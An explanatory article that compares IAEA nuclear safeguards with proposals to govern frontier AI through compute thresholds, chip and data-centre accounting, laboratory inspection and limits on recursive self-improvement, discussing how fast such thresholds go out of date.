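# Nuclear-style safeguards for AI: banning recursive self-improvement, certifying and inspecting frontier laboratories

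## How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear-style safeguards for AI are proposals to govern the most capable AI systems with tools that governments first built to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Three tools recur in these proposals. The first is a ban or limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and engineering to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The second is inspection of frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general models. The third is certification, a formal finding by a qualified body that a model, developer or country meets a stated standard. Politicians, researchers and AI executives have proposed versions of all three since 2023, and have pressed them harder since the summer of 2026. They most often have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body that sends inspectors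 to nuclear sites around the world.

The IAEA opened in 1957. Its task arises from the fact that uranium and plutonium can be used in a power station or a bomb, and some of the plants that prepare them for power stations can also prepare them for bombs. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the five states that already had the bomb.

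### Safeguards, safety and security

Nuclear officials distinguish between safeguards, safety and security, which people arguing about AI often confuse. Safeguards are measures an outside body uses to check that material declared for peaceful use is not diverted to weapons. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm they do. Security means stopping theft and sabotage.

Nuclear safety, security and safeguards address different threats. Safety engineers worry about pump failures, operator errors and earthquakes. Security staff, who work for the plant or its government, worry about thieves and saboteurs. Safeguards inspectors come from an international body because the government itself might be cheating. Safety and security are mostly national responsibilities, with a national regulator licensing each reactor and the IAEA supplying standards and advice, whereas safeguards rest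 on a binding agreement between the state and the IAEA.

In his June 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, Director General Rafael Grossi reported both a safety problem and a safeguards problem. The safety problem was at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates, where a drone had damaged an electrical installation and backup diesel generators had to take over. Radiation stayed normal and nobody was hurt. The safeguards problem was that the agency had lost track of 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which would have been just as serious even if all of it were stored safely.

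The same division applies to AI. A model that behaves in harmful ways its developer never intended is a safety problem, and a spy who copies a model's file is a security problem. Safeguards would address a laboratory or government that secretly breaks its promises. A safety test of a finished model is weak evidence of compliance, because a cheat would not submit the forbidden model for testing.

### A comprehensive safeguards agreement, step by step

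Almost every state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The IAEA has both the right and the duty to ensure that these safeguards are applied.

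Safeguards are less strict for other states. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) make voluntary offers, in which they list some or all of their civilian facilities and the IAEA selects a few to inspect. Three states outside the treaty accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

**Declaration.** The state first reports all its nuclear material, then keeps the account current and gives notice of transfers. For each facility, it fills in a questionnaire on the layout of the plant and on the form, quantity, location and flow of the material inside. The IAEA uses the answers to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it can measure all material entering or leaving. It also chooses the measurement points and lists the equipment the plant cannot run without. States must report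 a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Most of the information the agency uses comes from the inspected states themselves, as the IAEA acknowledges in its brochure *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, and the remaining steps test that information.

**Measurement.** The IAEA compares this step to a bank audit. Inspectors check the facility's books against the state's reports, then check that the material is there. They count items, weigh them, hold radiation detectors to them, and send small samples to the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, for chemical analysis.

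Inspectors rarely measure everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has emptied eight. An inspector who checks *n* cans at random has a roughly (1 − *n*/1000)⁸ chance of missing all eight. Getting that chance below 10% means checking about 250 cans, while checking 83 gives an even chance of finding at least one empty can. Even odds are a normal target for less sensitive material. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary gives the example of a 50% chance of detecting gross defects in fresh reactor fuel. A state that plans to cheat has to weigh the risk of being caught, and it faces that risk again at the next visit.

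Seals and cameras keep a measurement valid after the inspector leaves. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera has recorded nobody near it, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives cameras over spent-fuel stores and seals on reactor components as typical examples. Some instruments send authenticated data straight to the agency, which reduces the number of visits needed. All this equipment preserves what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". When that continuity is lost, as it was in Iran after the military attacks of June 2025, inspectors can no longer rely on old measurements to establish where the material is now.

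**Inspection.** How often the IAEA inspects a state depends on the state's technical capability. For each state, the agency works out "acquisition paths", sequences of steps that would produce enough metal for a bomb. A state might, for example, divert declared spent fuel, secretly separate its plutonium at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The agency then estimates how long each path would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) classes paths of up to two years as near term, those of two to five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. The agency checks more often and more intensively where paths are short or materials are sensitive. The analysis doesn't consider a government's intentions, so the agency can treat states differently without accusing any of them.

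Inspectors also compare the building with its declared design, since an operator can cheat by changing the pipework as well as by falsifying records. They watch for known tricks, such as false shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies, obstacles to access, and material that a state borrows from another plant during an inspection.

Once a year, the agency reviews all its information on each state and decides what it can conclude. It must have done enough checking and followed up the anomalies it found, and it considers whether any sign of diversion or misuse remains. If it has been unable to check, it draws no conclusion, which is not a finding of guilt.

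The agency reports its findings each year in the Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee it. The board can find a state in breach and refer it to the United Nations Security Council. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered in the June 2026 debate on the report for 2025, describes uneven results. The agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities. It drew a conclusion for Ukraine despite the war, but a more limited one than it would give in peacetime. It drew none for states that still hold an outdated protocol, meant for countries with little nuclear material, that suspends most of the reporting and checking.

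The inspectorate that does all this is small. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. It employs a core of about 275 inspectors in a safeguards department of almost 850 people. The inspectors cover more than 1,300 sites and spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, or roughly eleven days per site. The regular safeguards budget is about €150 million a year or slightly more. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a growing workload and tight budgets among the department's main difficulties.

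### How much material, and how fast

An inspectorate with limited staff needs to know how much missing material matters, so the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one bomb cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. These figures allow for losses in processing and machining, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is a plausible allowance for a first attempt at a similar design. Critics, including the physicist Thomas Cochran, have long argued that the agency's threshold is too lax because a skilled designer could use far less.

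For low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon. Grossi said in an IAEA speech in November 2025 that the agency had more than 240,000 significant quantities under safeguards in 2024.

Inspectors also need to detect a theft quickly, because detection is of little help once the bomb is built. The agency therefore ties its detection goals to conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into metal bomb parts. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The agency assumes that the state has already built the conversion plant, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and finished every non-nuclear component of the weapon, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. The conversion times below come from the current glossary, and the detection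 goals follow the scheme of its earlier edition, IAEA (2001).

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
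| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

As the top row shows, a state that stole finished metal could in principle make weapon components from it before the next monthly check. The agency accepts even longer intervals in some countries. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that this happens where inspectors have concluded that a state has no undeclared activities, because the pessimistic conversion times assume a secret conversion plant.

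Iran's 440 kg stock of uranium enriched to about 60% contained some 260 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA reminded Iran that the goal was to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. By June 2026, inspectors had not verified the stock for almost a year.

### The material balance and its limits

Material accountancy, the measured balance of all nuclear material at a site, comes down to one line of arithmetic:

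material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken any material, the equation would give zero. The result is close to zero at an ordinary power station, because fuel arrives and leaves as numbered assemblies, each several metres long, which an inspector can count. Accounting is harder at bulk plants, where the material is a liquid or a powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every figure in the equation has some error.

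A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do, might measure it to within 1%, a respectable accuracy for such a plant. The uncertainty in its yearly balance would then be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors set the alarm to go off falsely one year in twenty, it will sound when about 130 kg appears to be missing. A state that secretly removed 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. The material balance alone would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if the state took about 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

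Balancing the material accounts more often helps, up to a point. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, so, leaving aside errors in measuring the standing stock, the monthly uncertainty is under 7 kg and a sudden loss of 8 kg has about a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm. But with twelve tests a year, a plant that has lost nothing has nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm. A thief can also take less than a kilogram at a time ("protracted diversion" in the glossary). And a scale that always reads slightly high makes the same error every month, so averaging does not remove it.

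Accountancy alone therefore cannot settle whether material has been diverted from a large bulk plant. Cameras, seals, flow monitors and design checks add evidence about whether anyone opened a valve or moved a container, and that evidence does not get worse as throughput grows. But all the measures described so far apply only to material and buildings that the state has told the agency about.

### Iraq, 1991, and the Additional Protocol

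Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre south-east of Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel of its research reactors and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings on the same site.

Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider powers than any safeguards agreement did. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks leaving a military site with large pieces of equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, electromagnetic machines for separating uranium isotopes. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan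 Project and later published much of it, considering it obsolete. Inspectors later found an industrial calutron plant at Tarmiya and a separate effort to build centrifuges.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb. The project was directly relevant to the detection goals because its planners intended to use the months between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted them, and the outside world learned the details only in 1995.

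The agreement limited routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities. Inspectors could verify that a declaration was correct, but even careful inspectors had little means of learning whether it was complete. INFCIRC/153 did allow "special inspections" elsewhere, but the agency needed a reason to request one and found none in its usual sources. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace how the system evolved and treat 1991 as the dividing line between the original NPT safeguards and later approaches that evaluate a state as a whole. An IAEA booklet on strengthened safeguards describes the new aim as credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities, in addition to assurance about its declared stock.

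The agency could do part of this under its existing powers. It began to ask for design information when a state decided to build a plant. Previously, it had usually accepted this information six months before nuclear material arrived. It also bought satellite images and took dust samples at sites it already visited. Other measures needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state may add to its safeguards agreement.

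- **What states declare.** A state that adopts it reports on activities that involve no nuclear material at all: research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and similar equipment, exports of such equipment, and its general plans for the next ten years. It also reports its uranium mines and describes every building on a nuclear site.
- **Where inspectors may go.** Under "complementary access" they can visit any place on a nuclear site and other declared locations, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state never declared. A state that cannot grant such a request must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.
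- **What they may do there.** They can wipe surfaces for dust. Enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that survive cleaning, and a laboratory can identify them in single particles.

States also won protections. A host may arrange "managed access", for instance by covering equipment or switching off screens, to hide commercial secrets and information useful to bomb-makers, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that prompted their visit. The agency also agreed not to check the new declarations mechanically or systematically. Complementary access is for resolving doubts and looking for undeclared work, and is much narrower than a right to go anywhere at any time.

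For a state with only the basic agreement, the agency can conclude each year only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol in force, the agency may reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use, after an evaluation that can take years. For 2025 it drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both the agreement and the protocol.

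The protocol remains voluntary. By the middle of 2025, nearly three decades after the board approved it in response to Iraq, 144 states had a protocol in force. Another 47 states with safeguards agreements, about a quarter of the states under safeguards, did not.

### How laboratories make a frontier model

AI also starts with a physical supply chain. Frontier laboratories train their models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators. A handful of companies design these chips, and even fewer factories make the most advanced ones. Operators install them by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, linked by fast networks so that they work as one machine.

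The first stage is pre-training. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program feeds the model text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of fragments produces a system that can write, translate, program and reason.

Engineers call the work compute and count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments. For a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments, that gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 50,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about two weeks. These are round numbers for illustration, and laboratories have done larger runs.

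Next, in post-training, staff train the raw model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much of the compute here goes into generating attempts, so the work can spread over separate clusters more easily than pre-training can. Post-training has no natural end point. A laboratory saves copies of the weights as it goes, and can return to an old copy months later and train it in a new direction.

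The result is a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example would take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model, though running it at scale still takes many chips.

The laboratory's own staff usually get to use a new model first, which is called internal deployment. The model writes code, runs experiments, generates training data or helps test its successor. This can go on for months before the public hears of the model, or without the model ever being released. Most leading American laboratories release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on their own or rented servers, so they can watch how people use the model, change it or withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall them.

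## What could be counted in place of uranium and plutonium

Nuclear safeguards depend on the physical properties of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Both are scarce, inspectors can measure them, and stealing some reduces the amount left. Similar safeguards for AI would need to count something with comparable properties.

### The first proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate that month, as Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman signed with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority to oversee every project above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority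 could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then write them into law. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three founders thought tracking compute and energy use gave the plan some hope of working.

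Nuclear specialists objected within weeks. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Ian Stewart (2023) pointed out that states built nuclear safeguards only after agreeing on the threat. He saw no established path from AI to catastrophe, and so no basis for collective action. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies differ too much because AI is intangible. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* adds that private companies dominate AI, whereas governments built the nuclear industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warned that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

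Stewart's point is political, so better measurement would not answer it. The complaint that AI is intangible is easier to test, because it is true of only some parts of AI. Building a frontier model requires chips, data centres to house them, computation, algorithms and skilled people, and it produces a file of weights. The table compares these with bomb material.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Detectable from outside? | Measurable? | Hard to copy? |
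|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium | Yes | At close range, or from traces in dust | Yes, by weight and chemical analysis | Yes |
| AI chips | Yes, at present | Poorly, once sold | Yes, by number and type | Yes |
| Data centres | The largest are | Yes, if large | Roughly, from power and cooling | Yes |
| Training compute | At frontier scale | Only through chips and power | Yes, with access to the operator's records | Yes, but its product is not |
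| Weights | No, once published or stolen | No | File size, which reveals little | No |
| Algorithms | No, once known | No | No | No |
| Skilled people | Yes | Partly | By head count | Slow to train |

### Chips

AI chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in these chips, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the lithography machines used to make the finest features. This is a narrower bottleneck than uranium enrichment ever had. Ownership is also concentrated, with five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

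An inspectorate could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory, with the cooperation of a few firms. Finding the chips already sold is harder. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. Analysts add up chips of different strengths in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, a processor released in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. An error that large in the opening inventory would be a poor start for material accountancy.

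Chips also improve, whereas the weapons potential of eight kilograms of plutonium stays the same. The H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's flagship of 2016, and performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Inspectors would have to weight each chip by type and update the weights with each generation. The total they would have to track is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

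A count of chips would not show what they are used for. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest is used to rank social media posts, run smaller models, generate video and do biology research, among other things. Nuclear material also has peaceful uses, but a state that diverts spent reactor fuel must move it and separate the plutonium chemically, while a data centre operator can divert chips by starting a different program.

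### Data centres

The largest AI data centers use too much power to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

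Analysts find AI data centers using satellite images and building permits. According to Epoch AI's methodology, the identifying features are cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators and a nearby substation. This also works across borders. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Analysts can also use images to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that activity on the ground did not match the commercial announcements.

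The method is less reliable for smaller sites and for questions that need exact answers. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is good enough to rank sites but too imprecise to account for all the chips. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they may use a lot of power. In September 2026 the group's public tracker covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Governments would do better because they have better satellites and can demand electricity records. But even they could not tell from satellite images or electricity records whether the chips were training a frontier model or serving customers.

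### Weights, algorithms and people

A model's weights are the part of AI most like a finished weapon, but they are also the least suited to accounting. If a spy copies them, the original stays where it was, so an inspector doing a material balance would find nothing missing. A laboratory can guard its weights and compute a digital fingerprint that identifies exact copies, but a little further training changes both the weights and the fingerprint.

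Algorithms are even harder to track, since an important one may fit in a few pages. Knowledge of bomb-making, such as the calutron method that Iraq adopted, also spread for decades, but safeguards remained useful because a state with the knowledge still needed the material. The comparable question for AI is how much hardware a developer with good algorithms still needs, and the answer changes from year to year.

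Skilled people are scarce. Epoch AI recounts that in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg courted researchers for Meta with enormous pay offers and hand-delivered soup. During the Manhattan Project, one government could gather most of the relevant experts at guarded sites. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, that governments today have no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. A register of researchers could help an inspector decide where to look, for instance if thirty specialists in large training runs joined an unknown company in the same month. But it could not show what they were building, and free societies would resist it.

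### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Compute is less tangible than chips, but lawmakers have preferred to count it because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate the compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. A regulator can therefore apply a rule before there is a model to test.

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", according to an Epoch AI study of how many models will exceed such thresholds. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers use 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded. Exceeding a threshold imposes duties on the developer but does not ban the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models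 to scrutinize more closely, and says regulators should update them and combine them with other measures.

Rough correlation is enough if the number is used only as a filter, but the standard is much stricter if it is to serve the same purpose as the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, because it must then mark the point below which nobody can do what is forbidden.

### Aguirre's accounting and caps

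The most developed attempt to use compute in this stricter way comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computation with enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He considers chips easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks and meters into them.

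The accounting rules in the *Appendixes* to Keep The Future Human count every computation that could have changed a given model output had its result been different. This includes running the model, training it, fine-tuning it and preparing its data. If another model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. For example, if a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the answers of a large one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the small model's total is 5.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An ordinary count would give 10²⁴, about 500 times less.

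On this basis Aguirre proposes two caps, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The second is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s at full capacity. Developers would register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any tightly linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. The American government would begin by asking companies to halt runs that might break the training cap. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could give strong guarantees of safety.

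When Aguirre published the proposal in early 2025, the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was above every existing model, but not by much. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the cap. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace it doubles in roughly five months. Meta's Prometheus site, which had the capacity of about 760,000 H100s in late May 2026, could do 10²⁷ useful FLOP in under six weeks if it did nothing else. A government that adopted the cap now would therefore stop training runs that laboratories already have the hardware to do.

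The backward-looking count deals with imitation better than any law in force, but it is much harder to check. An inspector can estimate a run's own compute from chips and hours, but adding the inherited compute requires knowing where the training data came from, which the weights do not record. Much recent text on the web comes from language models, so under a strict reading of the rule, a small university model's total would include the training compute of every large model whose writing it had absorbed. A looser reading would let a laboratory avoid counting a large model's compute by having people lightly edit its output. The rules also leave out trial models that people train, compare and discard. Laboratories use these experiments to find better algorithms, which are the main reason a compute cap goes out of date.

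### How fast a threshold ages

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed in ninety days would need about 32,000 chips, if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. Each chip would then do 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the ninety days. At the H100's launch price, the chips would cost $1.1 billion. At about 1,000 watts each, they would draw about 32 megawatts, which is below the size at which Epoch AI reliably finds sites. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in the median smuggling estimate would be enough for twenty such runs at once.

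If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, it will be 27 times lower after three years, and about 1,200 chips would be enough. They would cost $40 million and draw 1.2 megawatts.

A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year, but one recent source for it, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured the cost of running open models at a given level of performance, excluding the fall in hardware prices. For training, the best current estimate is higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and estimated about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. This is Ho's own tentative judgement rather than an official Epoch AI figure.

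| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 3× (the assumed rate) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 640 | 13 | fewer than 1 |

At Ho's central rate, a run that needs a billion dollars' worth of chips today would need about a million dollars' worth in three years, which would fit in a few cabinets. These rows don't account for better chips. Hardware progress of 1.6-fold a year would cut the numbers by another factor of four over the same period.

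Published estimates vary even more widely than Ho's range, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the training data and model size fixed and finds only about 1.6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute needed to reach each level of ability, whatever methods the developer used, and gets about 60×. The broader measure is the relevant one for safeguards, since a developer evading the rules would also use better data and copy from other models. But MIRI's estimate rests on few data points and on benchmark scores, which developers can inflate by training for the tests. Ho also has doubts about compounding such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as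 efficient, although the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

Even at 2× a year, the slow end of the range, a threshold that was right when a parliament passed it is off by a factor of eight three years later. Because developers keep doing larger runs, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ line by the end of 2028. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to concentrate on the few most advanced developers, but lower it to keep a given ability out of unsupervised hands, so a single number cannot serve both of these sensible aims.

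### Other ways to stay under a threshold

A total for training compute also leaves out or miscounts much of what now makes models capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same analysis expected GPT-6 to return to a larger total, which would make the drop temporary. A rule can include reinforcement learning in the count, but a developer may continue it for months in separate clusters, with no obvious moment when the total passes the threshold.

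The training total excludes the compute used to run a model. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or as a hundred copies that check one another, can solve problems that it would fail to solve in a single quick attempt. Developers are buying hardware for this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. Aguirre's speed limit is meant to cover this use, but applying it would require a rule for when many copies of a model count as one system.

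Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes much less compute than training the large one did. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. BERT was tiny by present standards, so the ratio may not hold for larger models. If it did, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could nearly match one trained with 10²⁶, while staying below both the European and the American thresholds. Open weights can reduce the compute further, because a developer who retrains someone else's published model may need only a few thousandths of the compute originally used to train it.

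A developer could also divide a run among several sites. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned) lists distributed computing among the methods that may undermine compute-based rules, along with systems that combine several smaller models. Splitting a run doesn't change its total FLOP, so an honest developer would still report it, but an unreported run would be harder to detect. Ten clusters of 3,200 chips would draw about 3 megawatts each, too little for satellites to pick them out. Splitting slows pre-training, because the chips must keep exchanging updates over long distances, but it slows reinforcement learning less.

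### Why the largest sites still matter

Defenders of compute controls can grant nearly all of this and still argue that large clusters matter, because the leading laboratories keep building bigger ones. These companies have the best algorithms and could save a great deal of money if efficiency had made size unnecessary. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A better algorithm lets a laboratory reach the old level of capability with less compute, but it also lets the laboratory go further with a large cluster than anyone could before, and competition pushes it to do so.

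Some improvements also help much more at large scale. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The Transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, gains that laboratories make on growing runs will not carry over fully to someone trying to shrink a run, and the lower rows of the table are too pessimistic. The experiments were tiny next to a frontier run, so they give a reason to doubt those rows but not enough evidence to correct them.

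In that case, watching the big sites would gain time, and one can estimate how much. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP is within reach of anybody who can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips for some weeks, at a cost of up to tens of millions of dollars. Grok 4 took five hundred times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that first appears in a run of Grok 4's size comes within a renter's reach after about 2.7 years. If it falls threefold a year, the delay is 5.7 years, and across Ho's range the delay is anywhere from 1.6 to 9 years.

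The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way, and the IAEA has kept its significant quantity at 8 kilograms for decades. An agency that lowered a compute cap tenfold a year to keep pace with falling compute requirements would bring it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. Its inspectors would start with a handful of sites the size of power stations and end up checking on everyone who rents a few hundred chips.

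## How far AI already improves AI, and how it is measured

Compute thresholds go out of date mainly because researchers keep finding better algorithms, and AI systems now do a growing part of that research. A ban or limit on recursive self-improvement would apply to the research itself, and would need a definition of the forbidden activity and a way to measure how close a laboratory is to it.

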